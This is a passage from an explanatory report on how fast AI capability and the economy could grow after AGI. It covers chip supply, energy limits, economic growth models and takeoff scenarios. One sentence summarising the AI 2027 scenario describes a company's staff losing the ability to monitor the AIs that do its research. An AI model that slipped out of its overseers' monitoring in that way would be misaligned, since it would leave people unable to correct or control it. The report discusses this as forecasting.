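| AI Futures Project's 300 gigawatts | 10 times | 54 times |
| Compute keeps tripling every year, as in 2025 | 45 times | 243 times |

Europe 2031 checks its forecast that AI capacity will grow from 30 to 370 gigawatts against the supply of EUV lithography machines. It expects about 700 machines to exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could in theory make enough for 780–870 gigawatts, and the forecast growth would take about 40–44% of that output. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and expects about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the machines could add 235–260 gigawatts, so Europe 2031's forecast requires AI to displace other chips faster than Enverus expects.

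Enverus's own forecast is lower still, with annual production of AI chips reaching 25 gigawatts by 2030 (range 18–35). Even five years at that rate would add only 125 gigawatts. The forecast may be too low, because Europe 2031's current growth rate implies about 36 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026 alone. Part of the difference may be that Enverus counts only the chips, while the Europe 2031 figure covers whole data centres, including cooling. But none of these forecasts supports another five years at the pace of 2025.

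A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world's annual spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from roughly $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

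This helps to reconcile slower global growth with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s conclusion that chip supply is unlikely to prevent the largest training runs from growing at their current rate until 2030. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. The top of that range is about half of what all AI data centres could draw at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that growth gets harder at this size because developers, who once rented a small number of existing chips, have to wait for new data centres and chip plants to expand much further.

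### Moving data

More chips don't automatically make an AI think faster. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching uses far more energy than calculating. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the energy needed to read 64 bits from memory outside the processor at 1,300–2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation.

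Reading data from memory takes time as well as energy. A language model produces text in small pieces, each roughly a word, and must read its stored numbers again for every piece. Suppose a model has 100 billion numbers of one byte each, on a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes and do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Reading the whole model takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at about two operations per number, takes 0.1 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most 80 pieces a second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

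Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads each number once and uses it in every conversation, so in this example it could handle about 125 conversations before arithmetic became the limit, though none would run faster. So today's hardware is much better suited to running many copies of an AI researcher than to speeding up one copy, which matters if research depends on long chains of steps.

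Training uses the hardware more fully because the chips work on many examples together. But chips that train one model must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose two data centres train a model with a trillion parameters together and exchange two bytes per parameter at each step. A link that carries 100 billion bytes a second would need 20 seconds to send the corrections one way. To avoid that delay at every step, the developers would have to build a faster link, send less data or synchronise less often.

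Chips' computing speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of remote computing for self-driving cars, calculates that from 2020 to 2025 the computing speed of Nvidia's leading chips grew about 64% a year, or nearly twelvefold in total, while their memory bandwidth grew about 31% a year, or nearly fourfold. But engineers can change their priorities. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured in a way that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures cover only one year, but they suggest that bandwidth has not become a fixed limit.

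### One large machine or many copies

A developer could make a single model think faster by dividing it among many chips, so that each chip has less to read. If 100 chips shared the model in the example, each could read its part in 0.125 milliseconds. But the chips would then have to exchange partial results many times for every word, and the distance between them would start to limit the model's speed.

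Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond in a vacuum and about 20 in optical fibre. A signal takes 500 nanoseconds to cross a 100-metre hall through fibre, and in that time a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 1,000 cycles. If a model must send signals across the hall 200 times in sequence to produce each word, the delay is 0.1 milliseconds per word, which limits the model to 10,000 words a second. That is thousands of times faster than a person speaks, so signal delay inside one building would not rule out the thousandfold speed-up that Loosemore and Goertzel imagined. Real networks are slower because switches and chips add further delays.

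Over 1,000 kilometres, each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, and the same model would need a full second per word. Separate copies avoid this problem because each can run in its own building and send the others its finished results. A 5-millisecond delay doesn't matter for a report that took an hour to write. A large population of AI researchers could therefore spread across the world.

### The minimum energy of a computation

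Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy a computer needs to erase a bit, which means resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified this limit in 1961.

A box containing a single gas molecule can serve as the cell. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1, with a partition between them. To erase the bit, remove the partition and use a piston to push the molecule into the left half while the box stays at temperature T. One molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives:

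W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy leaves the box as heat. No other method can use less, because erasing halves the number of states the cell might be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder of the surroundings to rise by at least as much as the cell's falls. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because moving the heat back to room temperature would use up the saving, even with a perfect refrigerator.

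A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts and can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 170 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an ordinary circuit erases many bits in a single multiplication, perhaps around a thousand.

Reliability requires even more energy. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit held by an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). Keeping that chance below one in 10²⁰ requires a barrier of about 46kT, or 66 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary circuits dissipate at least that much energy each time they switch.

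| Minimum for one operation | Energy (joules) | Factors of ten below current chips | Years to reach it at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 8.2 | 56 |
| Erase 1,000 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.2 | 36 |
| Switch 1,000 bits reliably | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.4 | 23 |

The last row is the most relevant to chips like today's, and wires and memory would raise the minimum further. A reversible computer, which never erases its intermediate results, could in principle use less than any figure in the table. But it would have to run slowly to do so, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

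Using more electricity would add to the total. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates that 1% of the world's power, with no improvement in efficiency, would support about 10²³ operations a second. Chips at the limit in the last row could do more than 10²⁶ with the same power. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries nearly six million times as much power as AI data centres could draw at the start of 2026, so the energy supply would allow computing to grow by several more factors of ten, though collecting much of that sunlight would take an enormous amount of construction.

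Physics therefore allows roughly familiar kinds of chip to become at least 1,000 times more efficient, and very different kinds perhaps 100 million times or more, before counting any extra power. The forecasts for 2030 amount to growth of 16 to 54 times, and most of the growth in the higher forecast comes from building more data centres. In the first few years after AGI, the speed of construction would limit compute long before thermodynamics did. Efficiency now takes almost seven years to improve tenfold. AI designers could shorten that, but chip plants would still have to manufacture every new design.

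## Limits in the wider economy

Chips limit how fast AI itself can grow. Economists disagree enormously about whether very capable AI would also speed up the rest of the economy, including house-building, nursing and farming. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Writers on AI often call growth *explosive* when it exceeds 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years.

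### Weak links

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work a thousandfold. Those 80 hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other 20 don't change, so the whole job takes about a fifth as long. A millionfold speedup would save only about five more minutes. Economists call the remaining steps *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

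Getting five times the output also requires people to change jobs. Of every 100 workers, 80 used to do the work AI now does. If they can't learn the remaining work, the other 20 will still finish as many products as before.

Computers fit this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. In slides for a talk with the same title, he also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

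Real economies are less rigid than the 100-hour example because people can partly substitute one thing for another. But every task remains essential when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if AI supplied a share *s* of the economy's output in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also assume that the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ).

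| Share automated without limit | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The first row is about the size of the software industry, so unlimited free software would make the United States only 1–2% richer if nothing else changed. The second is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work. Automating all of that work would raise output by only about a fifth if σ is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs. The gains become very large only when few tasks are left for people and workers can move into them.

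### Simulated growth paths

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones built weak links into a model of AI and growth in 2019. In it, machines take over one task after another. As machines make a product cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and spending shifts to things that are hard to automate, which economists call a *Baumol effect*. This effect can offset the growing number of automated tasks, which may be why a century of automation left growth fairly steady. Growth stays limited as long as some essential tasks remain hard to automate. If AI could do everything, including research, the model allows a singularity in growth.

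Aghion and his co-authors had to assume a pace of automation, but Jones and Tonetti tried to measure it. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, no matter how much machines improved at the tasks they already did.

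Jones and Tonetti then simulated a loop in which better machines raise output, output pays for research, and research improves the machines. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern. In the other, every kind of machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
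| Growth in income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive, but only after more than 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If a few tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Income stays finite |

Newer simulations in Jones's slides are somewhat faster. In the second version, growth reaches 13%, and it does so by 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

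The long-run result is fragile. In the case where human tasks keep shrinking but never quite vanish, growth eventually explodes if a number Φ exceeds 1:

Φ ≈ (people's own productivity growth + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

Φ is about 0.98 with 0.5% for people, 1.7% for automation, 0.3 for σ and 3% for output. An automation rate of 1.8% would push it just above 1, and the 4% rate in the computer version would raise it to about 2. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and it isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.8%. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the lower bound on machines' lead in productivity growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The slow start depends less on these estimates, since even with a Φ of 2, an explosion would take decades.

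Critics object more to the model's structure than to its numbers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that research in the model improves all machines at once, although companies would have strong reasons to work on whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, which a company could add by buying more chips. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy. But the main evidence offered for such early robots is the rapid rise in AI's time horizon, which METR measured mostly on software tasks.

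*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that an explosion is possible despite weak links, even when tasks depend strongly on one another. In its model, AI collects data that doesn't wear out and uses it to improve at automated tasks and take over new ones. Growth can become infinite in finite time. Before that, AI may quickly automate a cluster of closely related tasks while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

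### If output can buy more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu begin by observing that an economy can use its output to add machines but not people, because population grows slowly however much the economy produces. If AI and robots could do every task, the economy could use its output to add AI and robot workers, which would then produce more output.

If twice as many machines and AI workers make twice as much, this loop gives exponential growth. Research adds to it, although the economy-wide counterpart of r, the returns to software research, is only about 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu take that estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites their work as a reason for doubt, because it implies that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Growth still accelerates, because doubling all inputs doubles output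 directly and adds about a third of another doubling through better technology. If a shortage of land cut the direct effect to 0.7, the two effects would still add up to slightly more than 1.

Explosive growth might not need better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that hardware able to match a human brain's computation cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output in machines and AI workers would grow by 30% a year. If a brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

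The calculation also leaves out robots, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, and the price of robots may affect growth as much as the quality of the AI does. They put the price of an industrial robot at about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000, and their formula would give growth of about 7% a year before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out robots. Growth could be much faster than that, because many AI workers would need no body and a robot can work nights and weekends.

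World economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even as computers overtook people at one task after another, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will speed it up. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a new technology usually doesn't accelerate growth, but argue that no earlier one could replace labour as a whole. If AI can do nearly all economic tasks, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Their forecast applies only if AI reaches that point, and most of the delay that Jones and Tonetti describe comes before then.

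### The industrial explosion

An economy of robots and factories could grow only as fast as it could build copies of itself, including the mines, power stations and chip plants it depended on. An *industrial explosion* would begin once AI and robots could build these copies without waiting for human labour. Doubling time is a convenient way to compare estimates of this growth.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
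|---|---|---|
| World economy, recent average | 3% | 23 years |
| China's sustained growth while catching up | 10% | 7 years |
| China's fastest single years | 15% | 5 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy run by machines | 40% | 2 years |
| Forethought's estimate for fully automated robot factories | 100% | 1 year |

The last figure comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and assumes physical technology much like today's. Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and a much later one in which microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

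Today's economy can be used to estimate roughly how fast an automated economy could double. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with buildings and equipment worth 2.5 times a year's output. If machines could run themselves and the economy reinvested everything, building a second set would therefore take two and a half years at present output. Robots don't need houses or shops, so an industrial economy could leave out much of that stock and copy itself faster. On this arithmetic, a doubling time of one to three years looks possible, but only if every essential supplier keeps up.

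That condition is difficult to meet. Chip plants currently take years to build, and a robot industry that doubled every year would soon run short of chips unless construction became much faster. Mines and power lines are also slow to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30% growth is only twice what China achieved in its best years, and that AI would help with the building. But China could copy or import existing technology, and had many people ready to move from farms to factories.

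Land and energy would allow a great deal of growth before they limited it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so an economy could expand more than 50-fold before running out of land, even without using it more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 16 years. Local shortages could appear much sooner, because people already own and live on the most convenient sites.

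### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an interactive model that combines AI growth with economic growth. It converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, and effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates what the economy produces and how much of that goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that are best for consumers over the long run.

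With its default settings, the model predicts world growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), call this extremely unlikely and find the model's general pattern more informative. Growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They then changed the model so that investors were unsure how far automation could go, AI companies captured only part of the benefits, and displaced workers could not change tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

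The earlier formula helps explain these high figures. GATE's default value of σ is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. If AI made the output of 30% of tasks unlimited and the freed workers and equipment moved to the other tasks, total output would rise about 2.5-fold at σ = 0.6 and 1.7-fold at σ = 0.3. At the pace Jones and Tonetti measured, machines would need 21 years to take over 30% of the tasks people still do. The table shows average yearly growth over that period and over a much shorter one.

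| Time to automate 30% of tasks | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 11% |
| 21 years | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Halving σ cuts growth roughly in half, while slowing automation to its historical pace cuts growth by more than three-quarters. Better estimates of σ would therefore resolve less of the disagreement than knowing how soon AI and robots will be able to do ordinary jobs.

The model also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that actual investment is too low. Investors may instead have noticed something the model omits. For example, GATE assumes that software can replace any worker without the help of robots, which makes automation look faster and cheaper. Other omissions have the opposite effect. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that the model leaves out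 AI's effect on other technologies, partly because including it would often make growth infinite.

### AI as normal technology

All these models describe what machines could do, but people may take much longer to let them do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which changed almost everything but took several decades to do so.

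Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and people's adoption of those products. A company can train a new model in months, but a hospital then has to find out whether a product built on that model works for its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in early tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around the motors.

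Some delays come from having to test things in the real world. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years has to follow patients for five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads in small steps, because mistakes could kill people. Jones notes that this process has taken more than 20 years, counting from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

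One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign a factory. It could also take over a job as a new employee does, without the company reorganising much. New companies could start with AI workers and take customers from competitors that adapted slowly. AI developers are also the first to use their own systems, so the software loop can run before hospitals and other slow adopters change. OpenAI's researchers have already changed how they work within months.

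These replies are convincing for work done on computers, especially where mistakes do little harm. They are less convincing where a trial takes five years or where it is unclear who is liable for an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control deliberately, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI what to do and checking the results. If they are right, supervision would itself limit how fast work gets done. A company that removed it would gain speed and take on more risk, and competition might push many companies to do so.

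Some forecasts for the next decade are far below any in GATE. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, cited in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), projects that AI will make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's assumptions and found an effect about ten times as large as his. All three estimates concern AI that saves money on some tasks. They offer little evidence about AI that can do nearly every task, so they don't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu.

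### Regulation and the demand for human work

Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the use of data, or require a human in every courtroom and operating theatre. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be large. They point to Britain's bans on emigration by skilled workers and exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got workers and machines out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

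The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict the technology's use at home, where an inspector can find a robot factory much more easily than a stolen blueprint. Ordinary planning rules could slow an industrial explosion without anyone intending it. But a country that accepted the delay would risk falling behind one that didn't, so the outcome depends partly on how many governments accept it.

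People may also prefer to have humans do some tasks. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if a quarter of all tasks had to remain human for this reason, and σ were only a third, fully automating the rest would still make the economy eight times as large. That would mean growth of 23% a year if it took ten years, or 7% a year if it took thirty.

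Not every human task holds back the rest of the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the economy does ever more of the task or values extra units of it ever more highly. People could insist on human athletes, for example, without slowing chip production. For the same reason, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that energy use, chip production or military power could grow explosively while GDP, which depends on what people will pay for, grew much more slowly.

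### Growth, productivity and pay in 2026

The American economy did not grow explosively in 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI later does anything useful, so this investment doesn't show how much AI produces.

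Productivity is a better measure of what AI contributes. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and attributed some of the growth to AI. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. The newer figure shows no sign of acceleration, but these figures are noisy and the Bureau often revises them.

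Workers' share of income has fallen, as it would if machines were replacing them. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But in Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before AI could do much office work. Something other than AI had therefore been reducing workers' share for years, and may still be.

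Growth figures can already rule out some paths. For GATE's default forecast to come true, world growth would have to rise almost eightfold in 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's faster version, income per person grows by 6% a year in 2030, about three times the long-run American average, which would be easy to see in the data. In their slower version, the three possible futures look the same for 75 years, so growth figures couldn't distinguish them during that time. National statistics might also not show a software intelligence explosion while it was happening, because software is only about 2% of GDP and a better model adds little to the rest of the economy until people use it.

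## What a singularity could look like

The pace of an intelligence explosion could depend on many combinations of software, chips and the wider economy, but four broad scenarios cover most of them. AI progress could surge inside one company, speed up across many companies and countries, rise only as fast as people and robots build chips and factories, or level off after large gains.

The table describes what an outsider might see, with time counted from the day a company first has AI that can do all of its research. The entries are judgements about how each process would unfold, not forecasts.

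| Course of events | First month | First year | First decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst in one company | Little, except perhaps worse service as chips move from customers to research | One company's models pull years ahead of the rest | Whoever controls the lead largely decides what happens |
| Broad acceleration | Several companies release better models within weeks of each other | Discoveries speed up in many sciences | Decades of new technology, unevenly adopted |
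| Paced by chips and factories | Some better software and larger chip orders | Shortages of chips and power, and a building boom | Robots and factories multiply, and output grows visibly faster |
| Levelling off | The same as in a burst or a broad acceleration | Each new model adds less than the last | Cheap AI spreads, but its best abilities barely improve |

The first month would tell an outsider very little, because most of the early changes would happen inside the company.

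### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four technical pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Any of them could contribute to any of these courses.

*Scaling* means continuing to add compute and data and to build larger models. It could lead to superintelligence even if no single model became smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's, would be hard not to count as superintelligence. Whether this happens depends on how long the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing.

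*New methods* could replace today's large transformers, perhaps using hardware modelled on neurons or training by trial and error from the start. Researchers would probably search harder for them if scaling stalled.

*Collectives* of AGIs could do work that no member could do alone, as companies and research institutes do now. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But agents today are often copies of one model with different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. It is unclear how far a group of near-identical agents can outperform its members.

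*Recursive improvement* has three forms in this account, all with parallels in human history. AI can redesign its successors, much as evolution changes genes. It can leave behind proofs, tools and notes that save later systems work, as human culture does. It can also divide work more efficiently and use the savings to run more specialists. Culture has driven most recent human progress because genes change slowly, but AI can change its own design quickly, so redesign may matter more for AI.

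The pathways reinforce one another. Extra chips let a company run more agents, a well-organised group of agents finds a better training method, and that method lets the same chips run still more agents. A stall in one pathway need not stop the others. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues suggest that the world may go through a series of transformations rather than one sudden change when AGI arrives.

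### A burst inside one company

The best-known account of a burst is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026 this AI helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. The speed-up reaches threefold and then tenfold during 2027, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year. Its rivals start three to nine months behind. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the company's staff gradually lose the ability to monitor the AIs that do its research.

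In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described this as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. The group has revised its view several times since:

- **February 2026.** Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, and that AI's boost to research was only 17% of the forecast.
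- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%. They also added training time to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.
- **November 2026.** After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's boost to progress was five months *ahead* of the scenario. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

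The last revision depends heavily on METR's estimate, which was very uncertain. The group's methods also give different dates. Its main model predicts a superhuman AI researcher around February 2027 when it has to match the November speed-up, and later when it also has to match a much smaller speed-up in May. A simple extrapolation of staff surveys gives mid-2028. METR's findings support the scenario's speed, but not the rest of its plot.

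A burst requires software progress to keep accelerating on a nearly fixed supply of chips, so r, the returns to software research, has to be above 1. The leader also needs short training runs, a large share of the world's chips and enough secrecy to stop rivals from copying each advance. It would be strong evidence against a burst if rivals still matched the leader's best models every few months after the leader had automated its research, or if each software doubling took longer than the last.

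### Could one project outrun the world?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves a set of tools, uses them to build better tools, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

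Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had built the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nobody. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information now leaks between competitors much more than it did early in history, so followers can copy a leader's best ideas.

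Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this, together with early gains leading to later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, who invented the mouse, did not. A mouse makes a programmer slightly more productive, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. The Alignment Forum's entry *intelligence explosion* calls the strong version of this view a "hard takeoff", in which progress starts to happen on the timescale of transistors. Hanson did not see why AI would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

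Most of the industry's record so far supports Hanson. Gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements, and Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes leading companies overtaking one another every few months. But AI now does part of the research itself, which Engelbart's tools never did, and no company has yet fully automated the process. The record is therefore a better guide to today's competition than to competition after full automation. Even so, a small team seems unlikely to surprise everyone, because leading AI research now needs enormous numbers of chips.

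### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose two companies each increase their effective compute tenfold a year and one is three months ahead. The leader has 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times as much effective compute as the follower. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to make progress ten times faster. The follower reaches the same point three months later.

| Months since the leader sped up | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Leader's effective compute, relative to the follower's |
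|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 12 | 10 times |
| 2 | 21 | 56 times |
| 3 | 30 | 316 times |

After that, both companies move at the faster pace and the ratio stays at 316. The follower is still only three months behind, but the gap in capability has become very large. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2's. Counted in factors of ten, a 316-fold lead is nearly half of that gap. GPT-2 wrote mostly meaningless text, whereas GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

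The example favors the leader because it assumes that everything speeds up, including the supply of chips. If algorithms alone improved ten times faster, starting from Genewein and colleagues' figure of threefold a year, the lead after three months would be about 21-fold. Copying would also limit the lead. In the original example, a follower that learned the leader's methods after one month and sped up at once would hold the gap at tenfold. If the leader hit a ceiling, the follower would reach the same ceiling three months later.

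A lead in AI can also grow through the economy. A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some conditions the blocs converge, but in others the gap widens until neither policy changes nor market competition can close it. This widening can start with widespread use of AI, as well as with better AI directly speeding up AI research.

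### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who make the fullest case for a broad acceleration, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the events of the century after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, while decision-makers thought no faster, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

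Behind the claim is the same equation that describes the software loop, applied to technology as a whole:

(dA/dt)/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α sets the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Making that ten times faster for a decade takes two increases in effort:

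1. Effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make technology grow ten times faster at once.
2. New ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is another factor of 29.

Together these require about 620 times as much research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research effort AI could supply, starting from the point where AI does as much research as all human researchers combined.

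| Growth per year | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 5 times |
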